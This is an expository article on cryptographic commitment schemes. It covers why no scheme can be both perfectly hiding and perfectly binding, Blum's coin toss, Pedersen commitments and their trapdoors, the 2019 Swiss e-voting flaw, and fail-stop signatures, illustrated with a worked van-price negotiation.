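# Perfectly binding and perfectly hiding commitments against a computationally unbounded party

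## What is a cryptographic commitment?

A cryptographic commitment is a message that fixes a value without revealing it. One party, the committer, sends the message to another, the receiver. Later, in a step called the opening, the committer reveals the value and a secret random number, and the receiver checks that the two match the earlier message. The exchange is useful only if it is both hiding and binding. Hiding means that the receiver learns nothing about the value before the opening. Binding means that the committer cannot open one commitment to two different values, which is called equivocating.

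Suppose that Marta is selling a van and that the buyer, a company, leaves the haggling to an AI system. They agree on a rule: each side names a figure, and if the buyer's figure is at least as high as Marta's, the van changes hands at the midpoint. Marta would take 8,000 euros. The system may go up to 9,500. If both name those figures, the price is 8,750. But if Marta speaks first, the system can answer 8,000 and save its owner 750 euros, and if the system speaks first, Marta can answer 9,500 and gain the same amount. (Both sides have reasons to shade their figures anyway. The trouble here is only the advantage of going second.)

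A single commitment removes that advantage. Marta sends a commitment to 8,000, the system replies with 9,500 in plain text, and Marta then opens her commitment. Here Marta relies on hiding and the buyer relies on binding. If the system committed and Marta replied in plain text, the buyer would rely on hiding and Marta on binding.

### How the two phases work

In the simplest schemes, a public function takes the value m and a random number r and returns the commitment, C = commit(m, r). In the commit phase, the committer picks r, computes C and sends it to the receiver. In the opening phase, the committer sends m and r, and the receiver recomputes the commitment and accepts if the result is C. Many schemes also need a set-up step, in which one party generates public parameters for the function and the other checks them. The check matters because whoever generates the parameters may keep a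 trapdoor, a secret about them that lets its holder break one of the scheme's guarantees.

Without the random number, the commitment would depend on the price alone, and the buyer's system could run the recipe on every whole number from 1 to 20,000 to see which result matched Marta's message. Damgård and Nielsen (2008), in *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, warn that any scheme without random choices would be completely insecure for this reason.

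Damgård and Nielsen introduce the idea with a locked box: the committer puts a note inside, hands over the box and keeps the key. The analogy conveys the purpose well but misleads about where the security comes from. A box hides the note because its walls are opaque, and it binds the committer because the receiver physically holds the note. A digital commitment has no physical barrier. The receiver has every bit of it and can copy it, keep it for thirty years, and analyze it without leaving a trace.

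*Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes a simple game in which player 1 seals one of two alternatives in an envelope, player 2 picks one of the two, and player 1 then opens the envelope or destroys it. Player 1 wins if she opens it and the choices differ. With a real envelope, player 2 can only guess, even with unlimited computing power. If player 1 instead sends a perfectly binding digital commitment, the string matches only one alternative, so a player 2 with unlimited computing power can work out her choice before picking. To a player 2 with ordinary resources, the string looks random.

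### Hiding and binding as games

Cryptographers define both properties by how often an attacker would win a game. The lecture slides *Commitment Schemes* (2010) describe the hiding game roughly as follows. The attacker sees the public parameters and names two values, say 8,000 and 9,000. A referee commits to one of them and gives the attacker the commitment but not the opening. The attacker then says which value it contains. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the scheme is hiding if the attacker cannot do noticeably better. Letting the attacker choose the two values makes the test deliberately strict, so that it covers even a buyer who has already narrowed Marta's price down to two candidates.

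In the binding game, the attacker plays the committer. *Statistically Hiding Commitments and Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments from Any One-Way Function* (Haitner, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) defines the game for a single bit. The attacker goes through the commit phase with an honest receiver, then produces one opening to 0 and another to 1, and wins if the receiver would accept both. A scheme is binding if the attacker almost never wins.

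Each property comes in three strengths, which differ in the attackers they cover and the chance of success they leave an attacker. The statistical row uses a chance of 2⁻⁵⁰, about 1 in 10¹⁵, which Damgård and Nielsen give as an example of one small enough to ignore in practice.

| Strength | Holds against | Best odds in the hiding game | Best odds in the binding game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | any computing power | exactly 1/2 | 0 |
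| Statistical | any computing power | 1/2 + 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ |
| Computational | limited computing power | barely above 1/2 within the limit, possibly 1 beyond it | barely above 0 within the limit, possibly 1 beyond it |

Perfect and statistical guarantees are both unconditional, meaning that they don't rely on any problem being hard to solve, whereas a computational guarantee does. If r is 128 bits long and the best attack on a scheme is to try every r, a machine that tests 10¹⁸ candidates a second would need about ten trillion years to get through them all. But a better attack might exist that takes only an afternoon. The formal definitions describe what happens as the numbers in a scheme grow without limit, and Damgård and Nielsen caution that a problem can be hard in that sense and still be easy at the sizes people use.

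### What an unbounded party can and cannot do

An unbounded party has unlimited computing power. It finishes any finite search at once, so it factors any number, inverts any function, and tries every value with every r. That power covers computation and nothing else. Suppose Marta wants to hide a single digit m. She adds a random digit r, drops any tens, and sends the result, 7. An unbounded receiver can list every pair that gives 7 and will find ten of them, one for each possible m, with no reason to prefer any. The 7 does not contain the answer. (It does not bind Marta either, since she can later claim any digit she likes. No two-party scheme can make both guarantees unconditional.)

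An unbounded committer also cannot alter a message that the receiver has already stored. A receiver who read r off the committer's computer would defeat hiding, but commitment schemes are not designed to prevent break-ins.

No real machine, including an AI system, is computationally unbounded. But a system that discovers better algorithms can weaken a computational guarantee. For example, the AI company Anthropic reports that it used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find an improved attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme.

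### Flipping a coin by telephone

The standard example comes from *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981), which is older than most of this vocabulary. Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and want to toss a coin over the phone to decide who gets the car. Bob does not want to call heads and then have Alice tell him he lost when he cannot see the coin.

Blum's solution uses remainders. Two facts about them make it work, and small numbers show both. Let n be 77, which is 7 × 11. Four numbers below 77 leave remainder 4 when squared and divided by 77: they are 2, 9, 68 and 75. There is also a quick calculation, the Jacobi symbol, that labels each of them +1 or −1 and does not require the factors of 77. It gives +1 for 9 and 68, and −1 for 2 and 75. The toss then goes like this:

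1. Bob picks two large secret primes of a suitable kind, multiplies them, and sends Alice the product n.
2. Alice picks a random number x, say 9, and sends Bob the remainder of its square, here 4. This is her commitment.
3. Bob guesses the label of x, +1 or −1.
4. Alice opens by sending x. Bob squares it, checks that he gets 4, and works out the label. If he guessed right, he gets the car.

If hiding failed, Bob could read the label from the 4 and would win every toss. If binding failed, Alice could wait for his guess and then open to whichever number made him wrong, so Bob would never win.

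More computing power would not help Bob learn Alice's label. He chose the primes, so he can already calculate all four candidates, and two carry each label. To cheat, Alice needs a second number with the opposite label, but having both numbers would reveal the factors of n. In this example, 9 − 2 = 7, which divides 77. The same method works for larger n, so a committer who can equivocate can also factor n. Binding therefore holds exactly as long as Bob's primes, the trapdoor in this scheme, stay secret.

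Alice must still check that Bob has not sent her a rigged n, for which all the candidates share a label. In Blum's test, Bob sends the squares of 80 numbers, Alice replies with 80 random labels, and Bob must produce a candidate for each square with the label she requested. If n is rigged, he can pass only if all 80 of her labels happen to match, which has probability 2⁻⁸⁰. The scheme is therefore statistically hiding and computationally binding.

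Blum took n to be 160 digits long, assumed that a thousand Cray-1 supercomputers could not factor it within five years, and proposed a matching five-year limit on lawsuits over a coin toss. In 2003 a team based in Bonn factored a 160-digit challenge number. Blum's paper also sketches a scheme with the strengths reversed. Alice sends f(x) for a one-to-one function f, and Bob guesses whether x is odd or even. No amount of computing lets Alice change x, but Bob can learn the answer if he can invert f. Blum preferred the other design partly because functions that leak nothing about x might be hard to find, or might not exist.

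Neither binding nor hiding forces Alice to complete step 4. If she dislikes Bob's guess she can hang up, and Marta could do the same over the van. Blum's remedy is signed messages and a judge who can compel the parties to finish. In the game defined by Halpern and colleagues, a player who destroys her envelope loses.

### The mathematical tools

Later schemes replace Blum's squares with other tools, including groups of prime order. Such a group is a set of numbers with a prime number of members, in which multiplying two members always gives another member. For example, the powers of 2, taken as remainders after division by 23, form a group of 11 members, because 2¹¹ = 2,048 = 89 × 23 + 1 and so the powers return to 1 after eleven steps. In that group 2⁷ = 128 leaves remainder 13, so the discrete logarithm of 13 to base 2 is 7. With eleven members, anyone can find it by trial. In a well-chosen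 group with around 2²⁵⁶ members, raising to a power is still quick, but nobody knows a practical way to find discrete logarithms on an ordinary computer.

Goldreich's *On the Use of Complexity in Cryptography* describes a one-way function as easy to compute but hard to invert on average. Multiplying primes is the usual candidate. Computing 89 × 97 = 8,633 is quick, but recovering 89 and 97 from 8,633 takes longer. An attacker can invert the function by finding any input that gives the same output, even if it isn't the original one.

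A hash function shrinks a file of any length to a short string of fixed length. SHA3-224, for instance, has 2²²⁴ possible outputs, about 2.7 × 10⁶⁷. There are far more possible files than that, so some different files must have the same hash. The function is useful because nobody can find such files.

People already use hashes as commitments. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes SHA-3 hashes of reports on unfixed software flaws that the model had found. The hashes let the researchers show later that they had the reports in April 2026, without helping anyone exploit the flaws in the meantime. The paper adds that a hash does not show what a file contains, and that the file could be empty. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public ledger (2026) held 7,349 such hashes. The company names the affected project only when the disclosure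 window for a finding closes. It can also mark an entry as withdrawn, so the hang-up problem applies here too.

All of this rests on the unproved belief that one-way functions exist. Impagliazzo and Luby showed in 1989 that if classical commitment schemes exist, in which the parties exchange ordinary bits and not quantum states, then one-way functions exist too. Haitner and colleagues note that this holds even for schemes whose hiding and binding are both only computational. Conversely, any one-way function can be used to build a commitment scheme. Earlier work had shown this for statistically binding schemes, and Haitner and colleagues showed it for statistically hiding ones. A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle a famous open question in computer science by showing that P differs from NP, which means that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to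 find.

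## Why can no scheme be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding?

Suppose Marta commits to 8,000 euros with a perfectly hiding scheme. The buyer's system cannot tell from her string whether she committed to 8,000 or 9,000, however much computing power it has. So some random number must give the same string for 9,000, because otherwise the system could rule out 9,000 with unlimited computing power. If Marta finds that number, she can open her commitment to 9,000.

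### The proof for one message

A single bit is enough for the proof, with 0 standing for 8,000 and 1 for 9,000.

1. The committer picks a random number r and sends c = commit(0, r).
2. Perfect hiding means that a commitment to 1 produces each string exactly as often as a commitment to 0 does. A commitment to 0 has just produced c, so a commitment to 1 must sometimes produce c as well.
3. Therefore at least one random number s exists for which commit(1, s) = c.
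4. The receiver checks an opening by recomputing the commitment, and so accepts both (0, r) and (1, s).
5. An unbounded committer finds s by trying every random number.

Conversely, if no string opens to two values, an unbounded receiver can run the commitment function on every value with every random number until one pair produces the commitment c. Only the true value can produce c, so the receiver learns it. So if either guarantee is perfect, the other fails completely against an unbounded opponent. The proof is short, and *Problem Set 4* (Canetti and Haitner, 2011) assigns it as a 30-point exercise.

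Step 3 shows only that s exists, and finding it may be very hard. In Blum's coin toss, Alice's second opening exists as soon as she sends her remainder, but with a large n she would have to factor n to find it.

### Allowing a small error

Allowing a scheme to leak a tiny amount, so that its hiding is only statistical, does not get around the proof. A commitment to 0 and a commitment to 1 may have different chances of falling in a given set of strings. Haitner and colleagues define the statistical distance, called e here, as the largest such difference over all sets. It is 0 if the two kinds of commitment have the same distribution and 1 if they never produce the same string. An unbounded receiver's best guess of the committed bit is right with probability 1/2 + e/2.

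Let S be the set of all strings that a commitment to 1 can produce. A commitment to 1 always falls in S, and the gap is at most e, so a commitment to 0 falls in S with probability at least 1 − e. Every string in S has an opening to 1, which an unbounded committer can find. She can therefore honestly commit to 0 and later open the commitment to 1 with probability at least 1 − e.

Good hiding requires e to be close to 0, but good binding requires it to be close to 1. If the receiver wins the hiding game with probability 1/2 + 2⁻⁵⁰, the figure used earlier for statistical hiding, then e is 2⁻⁴⁹, and the committer's search for a second opening fails at most about once in 560 trillion commitments. To keep the committer's chance of success below 2⁻⁵⁰, e must be above 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰, and the receiver can then read the bit almost every time.

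### A toy scheme with six strings

A scheme small enough to write out shows both attacks. The committer picks a random number from 1 to 4 and sends the matching letter:

| Random number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to 0 | A | B | C | D |
| Commitment to 1 | C | D | E | F |

The distance is 1 minus the sum, over all letters, of the smaller of the letter's two probabilities. C and D each have probability 1/4 under both bits, and every other letter is impossible under one of the bits, so the distance is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The receiver knows that the bit is 0 after seeing A or B, and that it is 1 after seeing E or F. After seeing C or D, the receiver can only guess, with a 1/2 chance of being right, so the overall success rate is 3/4.

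An honest committer to 0 gets C or D half the time, which equals the 1 − e of the general argument, and she could then also open to 1. A dishonest committer doesn't have to choose her random number at random. She can send C every time, open it to 0 with the number 3 or to 1 with the number 1, and always win the binding game. So 1 − e, the chance that an honest committer happens to produce an ambiguous string, is only a lower bound on a dishonest committer's best chance of winning.

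This makes one-message schemes with fixed public parameters either perfectly binding or not unconditionally binding at all. They cannot be statistically binding with a small, nonzero chance of failure, because if even one of 2²⁵⁶ strings is ambiguous, an unbounded committer can find it and use it every time. If no string is ambiguous, an unbounded receiver can recover the message from every commitment.

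### Letting the receiver speak first

The receiver can limit the committer to a small chance of cheating by sending a random message first. Suppose he sends a random number q from 0 to 999. The committer then picks a random digit r. To commit to 0 she sends r, and to commit to 1 she sends r + q, subtracting 1,000 if the sum exceeds 999. If q is 500, a 0 produces a string from 0 to 9 and a 1 produces a string from 500 to 509, so no string could be a commitment to both. The two ranges overlap only when q is at most 9 or at least 991, which covers 19 of the 1,000 possible values. The committer can't choose q, so she can cheat only 1.9% of the time, however powerful her computer is.

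This scheme hides nothing, since anyone can see which range the string falls in. A usable version must scatter the strings so that a computationally bounded receiver cannot recognize the ranges. *Inaccessible Entropy I* (2020) credits Naor with the two-message scheme that does this.

Random public parameters can serve the same purpose as q. *Perfect Hiding and Perfect Binding Universally Composable Commitment Schemes* (Damgård and Nielsen, 2001) describes schemes whose guarantee depends on a public key. Some keys make the scheme perfectly hiding, others make it perfectly binding, and no key does both. In their version, a random key is almost always binding, and the small chance of failure comes entirely from the choice of key. A computationally bounded party cannot tell which kind of key it has without a trapdoor.

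### Protocols with many messages

Schemes with several rounds of messages raise a new difficulty, because the receiver may have secret random numbers of his own. The committer might find a second opening that fits the messages but conflicts with those numbers.

It never does. Suppose that the committer honestly commits to 0 and that the full record of messages is t. Perfect hiding means that t could also arise from a commitment to 1, with some other secret a for the committer and some secret b for the receiver. The real receiver's secret may differ from b. Now imagine replaying the conversation with a committer who uses the bit 1 and the secret a, against the real receiver. Each party's next message depends only on its own secret and on the messages so far:

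- The committer's first message is the one in t, since she has the bit and the secret that fit t.
- The receiver has already answered that message once, with the reply in t, and so gives the same reply again.
- Every later message repeats for the same reasons, and the whole record comes out as t.

The real receiver is therefore in the same position as after an honest commitment to 1. He accepts honest openings, so he accepts this one. The statistical argument also carries over, with records in place of strings. The committer follows the rules throughout the commit phase, so the receiver has nothing to detect then.

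Chailloux and Kerenidis (2011), in *Optimal bounds for quantum bit commitment*, quantify the total amount of cheating that must remain possible. They score a committer by her average chance of opening successfully when someone else chooses the bit, so an honest committer scores 1/2. They score a receiver by his chance of guessing the bit, so a receiver who learns nothing also scores 1/2. Let p be the chance that an honest commit phase produces a record that can be opened to either bit. A committer who behaves honestly until the opening scores at least 1/2 + p/2. A receiver who guesses at random when the record is ambiguous, and otherwise reads the bit from it, scores at least 1 − p/2. The two scores add up to at least 3/2, so at least one party scores 3/4 or more.

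That bound holds even if the parties have access to a fair public coin. Without the coin, two observations in the same paper imply a stronger result. The first is that any commitment scheme can be used for a coin toss like Blum's, where Alice gets the result she wants whenever she can open to the bit she needs, and Bob gets the result he wants whenever he guesses her bit. The second is that in any coin toss that uses only ordinary messages, one of two unbounded players can always force the result that player wants. So in every commitment scheme that uses only ordinary messages, either the committer can open to any bit with certainty or the receiver can read the bit with certainty. In the example with q, the receiver does this by always sending 500 instead of choosing at random.

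### What the proof assumes

The result depends on three conditions:

- **Only two parties take part.** Nobody else holds the value or deals out secrets. A public parameter from an outsider makes no difference, because the argument applies to each parameter separately.
- **They exchange ordinary messages.** Each party receives a string of bits and can keep it and compute on it. Quantum messages alone do not remove the limit, although they soften it slightly: Chailloux and Kerenidis prove that one party can still cheat with probability at least 0.739.
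- **Both opponents are unbounded.** The committer must have the power to search for a second opening, and the receiver must have the power to search for the value.

The proof also uses the usual requirement that the receiver always accepts an honest opening. The proof places no limit on the number or length of the messages or on the honest parties' computing power, so even two honest parties with unlimited computers could not build a scheme that satisfied both guarantees. Allowing more than one committer does help, which is why *Multi-Prover Commitments Against Non-Signaling Attacks* considers such schemes.

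### One unconditional guarantee is still possible

Limiting one party's computing power is enough to avoid the impossibility result. Blum's coin toss assumes a limited committer, and the reversed scheme he sketched assumes a limited receiver. *Randomness Certification from Statistically Hiding Commitments* (2026) defines commitments with a limited committer and includes a separate binding condition for committers who have quantum computers.

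Such schemes can work because the committer's search is very hard. In a long protocol she has already sent most of her answers by the time the last message arrives, so she needs a second secret that fits answers she can no longer change. *Finding Collisions in Interactive Protocols* (Haitner, Hoch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a machine with this general ability could also invert any one-way permutation, which is a one-way function f that maps n-bit strings one-to-one onto n-bit strings. To find the x for which f(x) = y, we can define a function that takes a bit and a string, and outputs f of the string if the bit is 0 or the string unchanged if the bit is 1. Given the input (1, y), whose output is y, the machine returns a random input with the same output. Only (1, y) and (0, x) qualify, so half the time it returns (0, x), which reveals x.

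Cheating is easier for the committer in a two-message scheme because she sees the receiver's message before she sends anything. She can then look for any two secrets that give the same reply but stand for different bits. If the scheme is statistically hiding, the secrets consistent with a typical reply divide almost evenly between 0 and 1, so two of them drawn at random will stand for different bits about half the time.

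Simon showed in 1998 that a machine for finding collisions, pairs of inputs to a function that give the same output, would not help anyone invert a one-way permutation. A committer with this machine could break the binding of every two-message statistically hiding scheme while one-way permutations stayed secure. Haitner, Hoch and colleagues extend this to longer protocols. If a statistically hiding scheme uses a one-way permutation only as a subroutine, its number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to n/log n, where n is the security parameter. For n = 256 that is 32, up to a constant factor, and known schemes match the bound. Naor's statistically binding scheme needs only two messages and rests on one-way functions. Statistically hiding schemes can also use a fixed number of rounds, but only under stronger assumptions, such as the existence of hash functions for which nobody can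 find collisions.

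## How does a Pedersen commitment work, and what happens when someone breaks it?

Blum's coin toss hides Alice's label even from someone with unlimited computing power, but it commits to only one bit at a time. A scheme from 1991 perfectly hides an entire number with one short formula. Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, needed it to split a secret among several people so that each could check their share without talking to the others. He adapted it from an earlier scheme by Bos, Chaum and Purdy.

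### The formula

The public parameters are a group of prime order q and two of its members, g and h, for which nobody knows the discrete logarithm of h to base g. To commit to a value m between 0 and q − 1, the committer picks a random r in the same range and sends

c = gᵐ · hʳ

She opens it in the usual way, with m and r.

As a small example, take the earlier group of 11 remainders after division by 23, so q = 11, and let g = 4 and h = 9. Since 4¹¹ and 9¹¹ both leave remainder 1, only the remainder of an exponent after division by 11 matters. Suppose Marta and the buyer have agreed on eleven possible prices for the van, from 5,000 to 15,000 euros in steps of 1,000, and numbered them from 0 to 10. Marta's price of 8,000 euros is number 3, and she draws r = 5. Since 4³ leaves remainder 18 and 9⁵ leaves remainder 8, she multiplies 18 × 8 = 144, which leaves remainder 6, and sends 6 to the buyer.

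### Why the commitment hides perfectly

All eleven prices fit the 6, each with exactly one random number:

| Value m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random number r | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

For value 7, which is 12,000 euros, 4⁷ leaves 8 and 9¹⁰ leaves 18, and their product is 144 again.

The same holds in any group of prime order q, because the powers of any element except 1 cover the whole group. As r goes from 0 to q − 1, hʳ takes every value in the group exactly once. Multiplying by a fixed gᵐ only reorders these values, so for every m and c, exactly one r satisfies c = gᵐhʳ. If the committer picks r uniformly at random, each c has probability 1/q whatever m is, so the receiver learns nothing about m from c.

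Even knowing the discrete logarithm of h does not help the receiver. In the example it is 8, because 4⁸ leaves a remainder of 9 after division by 23. A receiver who knows this and also works out that Marta's commitment, 6, is the remainder of 4¹⁰ can conclude only that m + 8r leaves a remainder of 10 after division by 11. This equation has two unknowns, and the table lists its eleven solutions.

The proof requires h to be a member of the group other than 1, so Marta has to check this if the buyer's system supplies the parameters. Suppose the system proposes h = 22, which is −1 modulo 23. Her commitment would then be 4ᵐ or −4ᵐ, and the system could find m by squaring the commitment to remove the sign and comparing the result with the eleven possible values of 16ᵐ. To check h, Marta can raise it to the power q, which gives 1 for every member of the group. Here 22¹¹ = 22 modulo 23, so she should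 refuse these parameters.

### Why two openings reveal the logarithm

Suppose a committer can open c both as (m, r) and as (k, s), with m and k different. Write h as gˣ, where x is the logarithm nobody is supposed to know. Then c equals g to the power m + xr and also g to the power k + xs, so the two exponents agree up to a multiple of q. Solving for x gives

x = (m − k) / (s − r)

where the division is modulo q. The denominator cannot be 0, because if r and s were equal then m and k would be equal too.

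With Marta's openings (3, 5) and (7, 10), x = −4/5. Modulo 11, −4 is 7, and dividing by 5 means multiplying by 9, because 5 × 9 = 45 leaves remainder 1. This gives 7 × 9 = 63, which is 8 modulo 11, the logarithm found above. Breaking binding is therefore exactly as hard as computing the discrete logarithm of h, which a committer with unlimited computing power can do at once.

To cheat, the committer must also find the logarithm in time. In Pedersen's secret-sharing scheme, the dealer can cheat only if he finds it before sending the last share. If Marta finds it a year after the sale, it won't help her if the buyer kept a signed and dated record of her opening.

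Pedersen's shares also rely on the fact that multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values. For example, a commitment to 4 with random number 3 is 2, because modulo 23, 4⁴ is 3, 9³ is 16, and their product, 48, is 2. Multiplying it by Marta's 6 gives 12, which is a commitment to 3 + 4 = 7 with random number 5 + 3 = 8. Systems for private money and voting use this to add up amounts or ballots without opening any of them. Pedersen's dealer publishes commitments to the numbers he computes the shares from, and each shareholder multiplies them together to check his own share.

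### Whoever makes h can keep its logarithm

Anyone can produce an h by picking an exponent x and computing gˣ. The result looks exactly like an h whose exponent nobody knows, but x is a trapdoor. Suppose Marta had computed h = 4⁸ = 9. She commits to 8,000 euros, hears the system's bid of 9,500, and now wishes she had asked for 9,000, which is number 4. She needs an r for which 4 + 8r leaves a remainder of 10, and r = 9 works. The price rises from 8,750 to 9,250. The buyer sees one valid opening and cannot tell that another exists.

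Pedersen's remedy is to have a trusted center choose g and h, or have the participants choose them with a coin-flipping protocol. Developers can easily get this step wrong, as happened in Switzerland in 2019.

Swiss Post, the national postal service, was then testing an internet voting system built by its technology partner, Scytl. Several servers in turn shuffle and re-encrypt the ballots, so that nobody can link a decrypted vote to a voter. A dishonest server could swap votes while shuffling, so each server must publish a proof that the votes going out are the votes that came in. The proof uses a version of Pedersen's commitment that holds a list of values. In *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) found that the code made each commitment parameter by raising a public generator to a random exponent. Each exponent is a trapdoor, so binding depended on each server deleting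 exponents it had generated itself.

Anyone who knows the exponent e in g = hᵉ can compute a false opening in one line of arithmetic. Changing the value from m to k means adding e × (m − k) to the random number r. In the example, 4 = 9⁷, so e is 7, and changing the value from 3 to 7 turns r = 5 into 5 − 28 = −23, which is 10 modulo 11, as in the table.

Lewis, Pereira and Teague describe two ways to change votes with this. The first needs the random numbers that some voters' devices used to encrypt their ballots, which malware on those devices could supply. The shuffle proof attaches a different weight to each ballot, and the weighted ballots must match before and after the shuffle. The cheating server can open its commitment falsely to move the whole weight of one ballot onto another that contains the same vote. The proof then no longer constrains the ballot that lost its weight, so the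 server can replace it. In their demonstration files, votes for candidates 2, 2, 3 and 7 become votes for 2, 3, 3 and 7, with a proof that passes verification.

The second way needs no stolen information. The last server in the chain also performs the final decryption, so it can read the ballots before adding votes for a candidate. This works only if voters may choose several candidates and the candidate's code number has a certain relation to the encryption parameters. Otherwise the server can still spoil ballots it dislikes.

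Scytl's formal security proof for the system assumed that the shuffle was sound. No change to the audit could have caught a manipulation either, because a false opening looks just like an honest one. The problem has to be fixed when the parameters are generated. If the software derives them from the output of a public hash function, anyone can repeat the calculation, and nobody has picked an exponent.

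On 12 March 2019 the Swiss Federal Chancellery (2019) announced a "significant flaw" in Swiss Post's new e-voting system and said the system already in use in four cantons did not have it. Swissinfo's *Hackers uncover 'significant' flaw in Swiss Post e-voting* reported that the Chancellery also said the new system, which Switzerland had never used for a real vote, did not meet the legal requirements. Swiss Post replied that Scytl had already corrected the code and that the error alone did not let anyone break into the system. Lewis and colleagues saw no sign of intent and thought a naive implementation by well-meaning people would explain everything, but they also noted that a deliberate saboteur would choose a flaw that looked like an accident.

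Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni had also found the problem independently. In *How not to prove your election outcome*, Haines, Lewis and colleagues later reviewed other shuffling software and called unverifiable parameters "fairly widespread". They also found more flaws in the Swiss system, including one in the older version that cantons had been using. As a result, no version ran in the May 2019 referendum or the federal elections that October.

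### When the receiver finds the logarithm

Suppose nobody planted a trapdoor, but after Marta has sent her commitment, 6, the buyer's system computes two discrete logarithms, 8 for h and 10 for 6. It still cannot read her price, but it can open her commitment in her place, to any price. The buyer might go to court with the opening (0, 4) and claim that Marta asked for 5,000 euros, which with the buyer's own bid of 9,500 would make the price 7,250. The court computes 9⁴, gets 6, and finds the opening valid.

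Marta answers with her own opening, (3, 5). From the two openings, the court computes x = (3 − 0)/(4 − 5) = −3, which is 8 modulo 11, and confirms that 4⁸ is 9 modulo 23. This shows that someone has found the discrete logarithm that everybody had assumed nobody could find, so the forged opening is worthless as evidence.

This defense works however powerful the forger is, because perfect hiding keeps the forger from knowing which of the q possible openings is Marta's, and any opening to a different value gives her the logarithm. She can work out the logarithm, 8, in private and publish only that, without disclosing her price. Publishing it proves that the assumption has failed and reveals only that her price isn't 5,000 euros. She must keep her random number safe, however. If she loses it, she cannot answer a forgery. If the system steals it from her computer, the system can present her true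 opening against her will, and she has nothing to contradict it with.

The defense has two weaknesses. The logarithm shows that somebody broke the assumption, but not who did. If Marta had found it herself, she could produce two openings and blame the buyer. And if a court responds by canceling the sale, anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can get out of any deal. Marta does not have to sell at 7,250 euros, but she may still lose the sale. Once the logarithm of h is public, everyone who has made a commitment under the same parameters can open it to any value, although the values inside stay hidden.

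The buyer has no such defense if Marta equivocates. She shows the court only one opening, and the buyer has no second one to compare with it, so a failure of binding can be detected only when the committer is the victim.

### Fail-stop signatures

Digital signatures face a similar problem. Damgård, Pedersen and Pfitzmann (1997), in *On the Existence of Statistically Hiding Bit Commitment Schemes and Fail-Stop Signatures*, ask what should happen when someone presents a valid-looking signature and the supposed signer denies having made it. A well-funded opponent may have broken her secret key, especially if she uses a short one because her device is slow, but people usually assume that forgery is impossible and that she is lying or was careless with the key. With an ordinary signature, nobody can tell which of these happened. A fail-stop signature lets the signer prove that a signature was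 forged, even if the forger has unlimited computing power. After the first such proof, everyone knows that the scheme has failed and stops using it.

*How to Make Efficient Fail-stop Signatures* (van Heyst and Pedersen, 1993) presents an early efficient scheme that takes its structure directly from Pedersen's commitments. The signer's public key consists of two commitments, p₁ and p₂. To sign a message m, she reveals an opening of p₁ · p₂ᵐ, which she can compute because multiplying commitments adds their values and random numbers. For example, if p₁ and p₂ are the two commitments from above, 6 (value 3, random number 5) and 2 (value 4, random number 3), the signature on message 1 is (3 + 4, 5 + 3) = (7, 8). The signature on message 3 is (3 + 12, 5 + 9), which is (4, 3) modulo 11.

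A forger who has seen the signature on message 1 and can compute any logarithm still finds eleven secret keys consistent with everything public, and each gives a different signature on message 3. If the forger picks one and signs with (6, 0), the signature passes verification, since 4⁶ and 6 × 2³ both leave 2 modulo 23. The signer compares it with her own signature, (4, 3), and computes (4 − 6)/(0 − 3) = 2/3, which is 8 modulo 11. This is the logarithm of h, which again proves the forgery. In general, the forger produces her actual signature with probability 1/q, which is 1 in 11 here and negligible in a group of realistic size.

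Van Heyst and Pedersen had in mind a customer who signs payment orders to a bank. The bank usually has more computing power than the customer, and with this scheme she doesn't have to trust that it has too little to forge her signature. But the bank relies on a computational assumption, because a customer who could find the logarithm could sign an order and then produce a false proof that it was forged. She must not choose h alone, because she could then pick one whose logarithm she knows.

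Each key pair can sign only one message, because two signatures give enough equations to solve for the secret key. Longer keys can sign more messages, but van Heyst and Pedersen report that unconditional security for the signer requires a secret key whose length grows in proportion to the number of messages. Interest in the idea continues, and *That's not my Signature! Fail Stop Signatures for a Post-Quantum World* (Boschini, 2025) brought it to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's post-quantum standards conference.

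Damgård and colleagues build fail-stop signatures from any statistically hiding bit commitment, not only Pedersen's, that the committer can open with one message and that anyone can check. For each bit of the message, the signer prepares two lists of commitments to random bits, one list for a 0 and one for a 1, and signs by opening the matching list. A forger has to guess the bits of an unopened list. Each wrong guess gives the signer a commitment with two openings, which she can show as proof of the forgery. To keep the chance of an unprovable forgery below 2⁻⁵⁰, each list has 100 commitments, so signing one 256-bit message takes 51,200 of them. This is far too large for everyday use, but the same paper gives practical versions that use hash functions.

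The reverse direction also works for schemes in which a signer cannot find two significantly different secret keys for her public key, which was true of every scheme known at the time. In these schemes, the public key is in effect a commitment to the secret key. It hides which secret key she has because many fit it, and it binds her to that key because she can find only one.

### How little such schemes need

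Pedersen's scheme stops being binding if discrete logarithms become easy to compute, but statistically hiding commitments as a class can be built from much weaker assumptions. Haitner and colleagues trace how these assumptions were weakened over time. The first constructions used particular problems in number theory. Later ones needed only hash functions for which nobody can find collisions, and then only a one-way permutation. Haitner and colleagues' own result, mentioned earlier, showed that any one-way function is enough, and no weaker assumption is.

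An arbitrary one-way function lacks the structure that makes Pedersen's formula work. Different outputs may have very different numbers of inputs, and an observer can learn something from that. The construction avoids this problem by using a weaker, two-phase commitment. The committer commits to one value and reveals it, then does the same with a second value. She may be able to cheat in one phase, but not in both.

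To turn this into an ordinary commitment, the committer sends a hash of her secret from the first phase, and then the receiver chooses at random which phase will carry the real value. The hash fixes which phase the committer can cheat in. Without it, she could wait for the receiver's choice and cheat in that phase. The receiver catches her about half the time, and repetition makes her chance of escaping negligible.

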